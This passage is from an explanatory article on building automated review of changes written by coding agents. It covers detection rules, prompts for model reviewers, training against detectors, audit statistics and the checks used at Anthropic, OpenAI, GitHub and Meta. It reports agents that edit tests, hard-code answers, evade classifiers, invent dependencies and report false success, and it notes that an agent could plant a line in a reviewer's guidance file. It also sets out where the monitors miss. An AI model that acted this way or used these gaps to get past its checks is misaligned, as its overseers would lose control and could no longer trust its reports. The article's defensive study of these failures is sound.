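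Rules to catch cheating by agents would need different building blocks. A typestate rule for the copied Django fix could track a commit instead of a pointer. A commit that was not available at the agent's starting point would enter the state "leaked" when the agent read it, and submitting a closely matching patch would be the violation. Somebody would still have to define "closely matching", and the analyser would need the full project history to identify which commits came later.

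### Adding the discovery to a reviewer's prompt

A quicker option is to add examples of the new behaviour to a model reviewer's prompt. Zhong and colleagues did this with six actions from Hodoscope's clusters on ImpossibleBench, such as an edit to a test's expected value, and added short comments. The original prompt already included instructions to look for cheating and never to accept changed tests.

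| Reviewer | AUROC before | AUROC after | Hacks caught before | Hacks caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The last two columns give recall at a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs. The examples helped the two weaker reviewers, at least in ranking the cases, but they made the strongest one miss 42% of hacks, up from 14%. Its AUROC fell by just 0.041, so a team that checked only AUROC might have overlooked the extra misses.

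The researchers suggest that examples can make a strong model focus on particular patterns and rely less on its own broader judgement. That is plausible, but they tried only one set of six examples and did not test which of them caused the drop. The examples also came from the same benchmark as the test cases, so even the gains for weaker models don't show that examples of one kind of cheat help a reviewer catch another.

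Adding a deny rule can create new false alarms, but it cannot make the existing rules miss anything they caught before. In that respect it is safer than adding a paragraph to a reviewer's prompt, which can change the reviewer's verdict on any case.

### Training an agent against a detector

A developer may also want to use the new rule during training, so that the agent stops cheating. Whether this works depends on how many cheats the rule misses. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing the tests, but nothing if it fails or the rule flags it. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. The rule flags 90% of cheats that edit the tests but only 10% of cheats that write the expected answers into the program.

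| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 |
| Editing the tests | 0.1 |
| Writing in the expected answers | 0.9 |

Training makes behaviour with a higher reward more common, so this agent would stop editing tests and start writing in the answers. Flags would fall while cheating rose. If the detector caught 90% of both cheats, honest work would get the highest reward, and the training could succeed. For that to happen in this example, the detector has to catch more than 60% of every available kind of cheat. On a harder task that honest work solves only 5% of the time, it would have to catch more than 95%. The agent can learn to cheat without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the detector misses.

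Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that when they penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, it could stop revealing them but still act on them. In the HackTrace experiments of 2026, a small coding agent likewise learned to evade the text classifier used in its training.

A team that trains against its rules therefore can't treat fewer flags as evidence of better behaviour. It also has to look again for new kinds of misbehaviour, since the training favours those that the rules don't cover. The team could use a tool like Hodoscope to compare trajectories from before and after the training, because a cheat that the training encouraged should be more common afterwards. Zhong and colleagues did not test this use, and it could fail if the agent had learned to make its cheating resemble ordinary work.

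## How should automated review of agent-written changes be built?

Once a team turns a discovery into a rule, it must decide what happens when the rule fires. The program can block the change, return it to the agent, or send it to a model reviewer or a person. The choice depends mainly on how often the rule is wrong and how much harm a miss would do.

A rule that blocks an agent's action should nearly always be right, because it stops the work before anyone has checked the verdict. A rule against writing to the hidden tests folder is reliable enough, since an agent has no legitimate reason to write there. A search for `git show` produces too many false alarms to justify blocking, but it can still select trajectories for a slower reviewer, as FrogNano's broad rules did for its judge.

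| What the program finds | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A precise rule matches, and the harm would be serious | Block | A write to the hidden tests |
| A precise rule matches, and the repair is easy | Return the change to the agent | A package with a published vulnerability |
| A broad rule matches | Send to a model reviewer, with the reason for the flag | `git show` in the trajectory |
| No rule matches | Send to a model reviewer, and a random few to a person | A new branch for one particular input |
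| The change edits the rules themselves | Send to a person | A new exception in a scanner's settings |

A less precise blocking rule can be justified when the damage it prevents is irreversible. If a developer needs ten seconds to approve a harmless command, and a missed harmful one could delete a production database, the rule may be worth having even if only one in a hundred of the commands it blocks is harmful. But it has to fire rarely enough that the developer keeps reading its warnings.

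Most of the cost of review comes from changes that no rule matched, because they make up nearly all changes. Skipping them would save money but miss most novel misbehaviour.

### What gets through two layers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents submit 10,000 changes, of which 80 contain known kinds of misbehaviour and 20 contain novel kinds. The rules catch 90% of the known cases (72) and, mostly by luck, 5% of the novel ones (1). They miss 8 known cases and 19 novel ones.

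A model reviewer then reads every change that the rules let through. It catches 60% of the remaining known cases (about 5) and 40% of the remaining novel ones (about 8). About 15 cases still get through, about 11 of them novel. The share of misbehaviour that is novel therefore rises from a fifth at the start to more than three-quarters among the changes the team merges.

| Arrangement | Known cases missed | Novel cases missed | Total |
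|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Reviewer reads every change the rules let through | 3.2 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| Reviewer reads only the changes the rules flag | 8 or more | 19 or more | 27 or more |
| Reviewer reads every change the rules let through, but has correlated misses | 5.6 | 15.2 | 20.8 |

If the reviewer reads only flagged changes, it can't find the 27 cases that the rules missed, however accurate it is. It can only clear flags, which is useful when most flags are false alarms, but any correct flag it clears adds to the misses. If it wrongly cleared 10% of the 73 correct flags, about 34 cases would get through instead of 27.

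Reading everything is expensive, though. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's Code Review costs $15 to $25 per review. At that price, reviewing the remaining 9,900 or so changes would cost about $150,000 to $250,000, or $12,000 to $20,000 for each of the 12 extra cases. If the reviewer also flagged 1% of the acceptable changes, somebody would have to sort those 12 cases from about 99 false alarms. A cheaper model could do a first reading, but it might miss more cases.

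### When two layers miss the same cases

The 60% and 40% in the example are the reviewer's recall on cases the rules missed. A team is more likely to measure recall on a test set of planted cases, many of which the rules would also catch. The reviewer may do worse on the cases the rules miss, for example because the rules and the reviewer both read only the diff and the evidence is in the trajectory. The table's last row assumes that the reviewer's recall on those cases is half as high, at 30% for known cases and 20% for novel ones.

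An experiment with coding agents shows this kind of overlap. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

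Auto mode allowed the other 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have rejected about 16. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and a similar decline in attention seems likely elsewhere.

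Anthropic also reports that real users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans may give people more to disagree with, so the two figures don't measure accuracy. Still, they suggest that a team should ask people for a few substantial decisions rather than hundreds of small ones.

### Random audits of unflagged changes

To estimate how much misbehaviour gets through, reviewers have to read a random sample of the changes that no check flagged. Reading the oddest changes, or comparing groups of agents as Hodoscope does, is a better way to find leads, but neither method gives the rate of misbehaviour among all unflagged changes.

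If 1% of the unflagged changes are misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing none. Finding no misbehaviour in such a sample therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate among unflagged changes. The same would have been true for FrogNano's unflagged trajectories.

A clean audit of 300 changes only puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate, or about 100 cases in 10,000 changes. The example contained that many before any review, so the audit can't show that review reduced the rate. After both layers, the true rate in the example is about 0.15%, and a sample of 300 would contain at least one case only 36% of the time. For larger samples, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of changes read, so a reader would need about 2,000 clean changes to lower it to 0.15%.

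These bounds also assume that the reader recognises every case. If the reader notices only half, the upper bound for 300 changes doubles to 2%. A copied fix looks like good code in the diff, so readers should also have the task description and the trajectory.

A team can pool the results of small monthly audits, but only if the agent and the checks have stayed much the same. At 300 changes a month, it would have read 3,600 after a year, enough for an upper bound of about 0.08% if it finds nothing. If an audit does find a case, the team can look for similar ones and write a rule.

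A team can review a larger share of the riskier changes, such as edits to build scripts, as long as it knows each change's chance of selection and weights each result by the inverse of that chance. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) used this method to check how a language model had sorted 4,661 instructions from files that developers write for Claude Code. The model had classed 3,791 of them as unrelated to security. Reviewers read 60 of those, so each one they read represented about 63 instructions.

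Yan estimates that the model found 67% of the real security rules. This implies that about six of the 60 unflagged items in the sample were real rules, representing about 380 missed rules in all. Because the estimate is based on so few errors, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 87%. Yan could not have made the estimate if the reviewers had read only what the model flagged.

### Checks at GitHub and Meta

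GitHub's checks on its Copilot cloud agent combine rules, a model reviewer and a person. Since June 2026, the same security checks have also covered agents from other companies, including Claude and Codex, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). GitHub also restricts the Copilot agent regardless of what the checks find. The agent can push to only one branch, and neither it nor the person who requested the work can approve the pull request. By default, automated workflows don't run on the agent's code until somebody with write access allows them.

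The agent tries to fix any findings before a person reviews the change, so the reviewer usually sees code that already passes the checks. Lunghi and colleagues found that a model can remove an analyser's alert without making the code more secure. A reviewer may therefore want to check the session log, which records the findings and what the agent did about them. GitHub's documentation gives no error rates for the checks.

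Meta uses automated checks to decide which changes need no human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. Most changes written by AI tools have to pass three layers:

1. Fixed rules exclude some code, such as open-source projects and code subject to financial regulation, and admit changes only from approved tools.
2. A trained model estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Depending on the tool's record, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes usually pass.
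3. A language model reads the code. It accepts the change only if every edit belongs to a list of safe types, such as removing unused code, it finds no sign of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any layer goes to a person. RADAR works like an allow rule, because novel misbehaviour can reach a human reviewer without matching a description of anything bad. It avoids that review only if all three layers wrongly classify it as routine work. Meta also caps how many changes each set of instructions can merge per day, and accepted changes wait for a set period when a person can still reject them.

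RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the merged changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These are Meta's own measurements. RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents even if the review adds nothing, so the figures don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. A cheat that causes no visible problem wouldn't appear in either figure.

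### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an agent's actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model called the classifier.

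The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. As in the worked example, a second reader that sees only flagged cases can remove false alarms but can't catch what the first reader missed.

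If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of blocks would be correct, even with just 0.4% of safe actions wrongly blocked. Anthropic limits the disruption from a wrong block by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and escalates to a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving an action, but it also removes some useful context. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

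In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

Auto mode can't catch an agent that weakens a test or hard-codes the expected answer, because edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. A team needs a separate review of the finished change to catch these edits. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, many of them made through file edits. The account is second-hand, and the testers chose the scenarios to be hard, so the figure isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

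### OpenAI's reviewers

OpenAI uses different reviewers for actions and for finished code. The action reviewer, Auto-review, checks Codex's requests to do something outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After the rejections, Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

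Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but these numbers don't measure whether its approvals were right, so Trębacz and colleagues measured recall separately on synthetic cases. They also warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act entirely inside the sandbox.

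The main published error rates for the two action reviewers are as follows:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Error rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions beyond what users had authorised | 17% missed | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed | Anthropic |
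| Auto mode, later version | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% missed | Anthropic, with a research vendor |
| Auto mode, later version | Synthetic attacks | 7% missed, down from 12% | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond what users had authorised | 9.7% missed | OpenAI |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed | OpenAI |

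The test sets differ too much to rank the two products. The highest miss rate comes from the only set of real misbehaviour, but that set has 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

The Apollo Research test comes closest to measuring how well the classifier catches unfamiliar attacks. Apollo, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic some successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. So the improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't been shown, though perhaps not to new kinds of attack.

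OpenAI's other reviewer reads pull requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only when its expected benefit is positive. If P is the chance that the comment is correct, the condition is:

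```text
P × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm > 0
```

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 15 minutes. A comment that would save five hours if correct is then worth making when its chance of being correct is above about 10%. If it would save only 20 minutes, the chance has to be above about 86%. A reviewer that applies one confidence threshold to everything will therefore either raise too many trivial points or suppress serious suspicions. A team looking for novel misbehaviour could send uncertain but serious suspicions to a separate queue, so that they don't clutter ordinary reviews.

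OpenAI reports that this reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. For pull requests written by people, 53% of comments lead to a change. None of these figures measures how many problems the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

They describe code review as one of several monitors, alongside checks on agents' actions, written reasoning and internal activations. OpenAI also watches for attempts by Codex to game Auto-review, and automatically stops a run after repeated denials.

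### Who may change the rules

An agent that can edit a rule can make its own change pass. The checks should run from a copy the agent can't edit, such as the version on the main branch, and someone other than the agent should approve any edit to a rule. The same applies to written guidance for a model reviewer. Codex's code reviewer follows guidance in `AGENTS.md`, a text file in the repository, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. If a reviewer reads such a file from the branch under review, an agent could add a line telling the reviewer to ignore hardcoded values.

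People also loosen rules, usually to avoid interruptions. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, and another 5% had allowed any shell command. Like the allow rule for `pytest`, these rules remove most of the protection, though auto mode ignores them while it is on. OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. One settings file always let Codex start another copy of itself with safeguards off.

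Administrators may have good reasons to switch off a whole check. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) gives the example of a project where CodeQL takes too long. A team should record who switched off a check and when, because otherwise a drop in findings could look like an improvement in the code.

Some rules are safe for an agent to relax. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes an experiment with ESLint, a linter for JavaScript and TypeScript. One of its rules warns about the type `any`, which switches off type checking for a value. Sometimes a precise type isn't worth the clutter, so the agent could either add one or suppress the warning with a comment that gives a reason, for example:

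```ts
// eslint-disable-next-line @typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any -- the service returns mixed types
```

The agent could also slightly raise a numerical limit, such as the maximum length of a file, if it judged that rewriting the code wasn't worthwhile. The rule still applied, so it would fire again if the file grew much longer. These exceptions were a good place for the developer to start reviewing, because they marked where the agent had made a judgement call.

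The agent didn't always use this freedom well. It often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through a piece of code), even though it could suggest good simplifications when the developer pressed it. The developer later noticed that this was the only rule without a message telling the agent that raising the limit should be a rare exception.

This arrangement suits lint warnings because a bad exception only makes the code harder to maintain. For a rule against editing tests or sending data outside the company, a plausible but false reason could do real damage, so the agent should be able to request an exception but not grant one. In both cases, a precise rule can list every new suppression comment and every changed limit for the reviewer, because suppression comments have a fixed form.

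### Enforcement or judgement

Some developers want programs outside the model to enforce the rules, while others would leave more decisions to models. Much of the case for enforcement is that agents don't reliably follow written instructions. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, argues that coding agents fail because the rules in their prompts and memory files aren't binding. Agents skip steps in their own plans and then claim to have finished. The group's proposed fixes include having the agent tick off a written plan and placing relevant rules at the top of the prompt, but the agent can ignore those too.

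Some experimental evidence supports the complaint. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that needed a package they couldn't legitimately obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or changed the tests. An agent called SetupX did so in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in its prompt. SetupX uses a second model to verify its work, yet it reported most of the fabricated set-ups as successes.

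A program could have enforced part of that rule by accepting a package only from an approved server and checking its hash, whatever reasons the agent gave.

But Matter's later results show that enforcement isn't the only remedy. A simpler agent built for the study fabricated nothing in 16 runs when it had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. With so few runs, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 17%.

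One reason to use judgement in automated review is that built-in controls can't enforce many of the rules people want. Yan collected security rules from 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and checked how many matched one of its built-in controls. Only 4.4% did under the strictest standard, and up to about 16% did under looser ones. The command `npm publish`, for example, releases a package to the public. A deny rule can block it entirely, but can't enforce "run `npm publish` only when cutting a release", because the rule has no information about whether this is a release.

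These percentages understate what rule-based checks can do, since Yan counted only controls that need no extra code. For example, no built-in control matches "Never commit secrets", but a team can add a secret scanner. But many of the other rules depend on what the user meant or approved, which no scanner can determine from the code.

Strict rules also work only if developers leave them on. Developers who are interrupted all day allow every Python command or turn the prompts off, which may leave them less protected than an imperfect model would. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review gives up determinism to judge a wider range of actions, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They argue that it is better than full access or careless approval, and Anthropic makes much the same argument for auto mode.

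That is a good argument for replacing routine approvals, but not for removing the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex keeps the same file and network limits when the reviewer is on, and only the decision about exceptions moves from the user to a model. If a team can state a limit exactly and crossing it would do permanent damage, a program should enforce it, because even a 7% miss rate is too high when one miss could destroy the only copy of something.

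A model is better suited than a rule to judge whether the user has agreed to an action, but a program can supply some of the facts. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now gives the classifier the project's current Git status. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A team that never publishes code could use a rule to block every push to a public destination, but a team that publishes some projects would still need a person or a model to decide whether the code being pushed was meant to be public.
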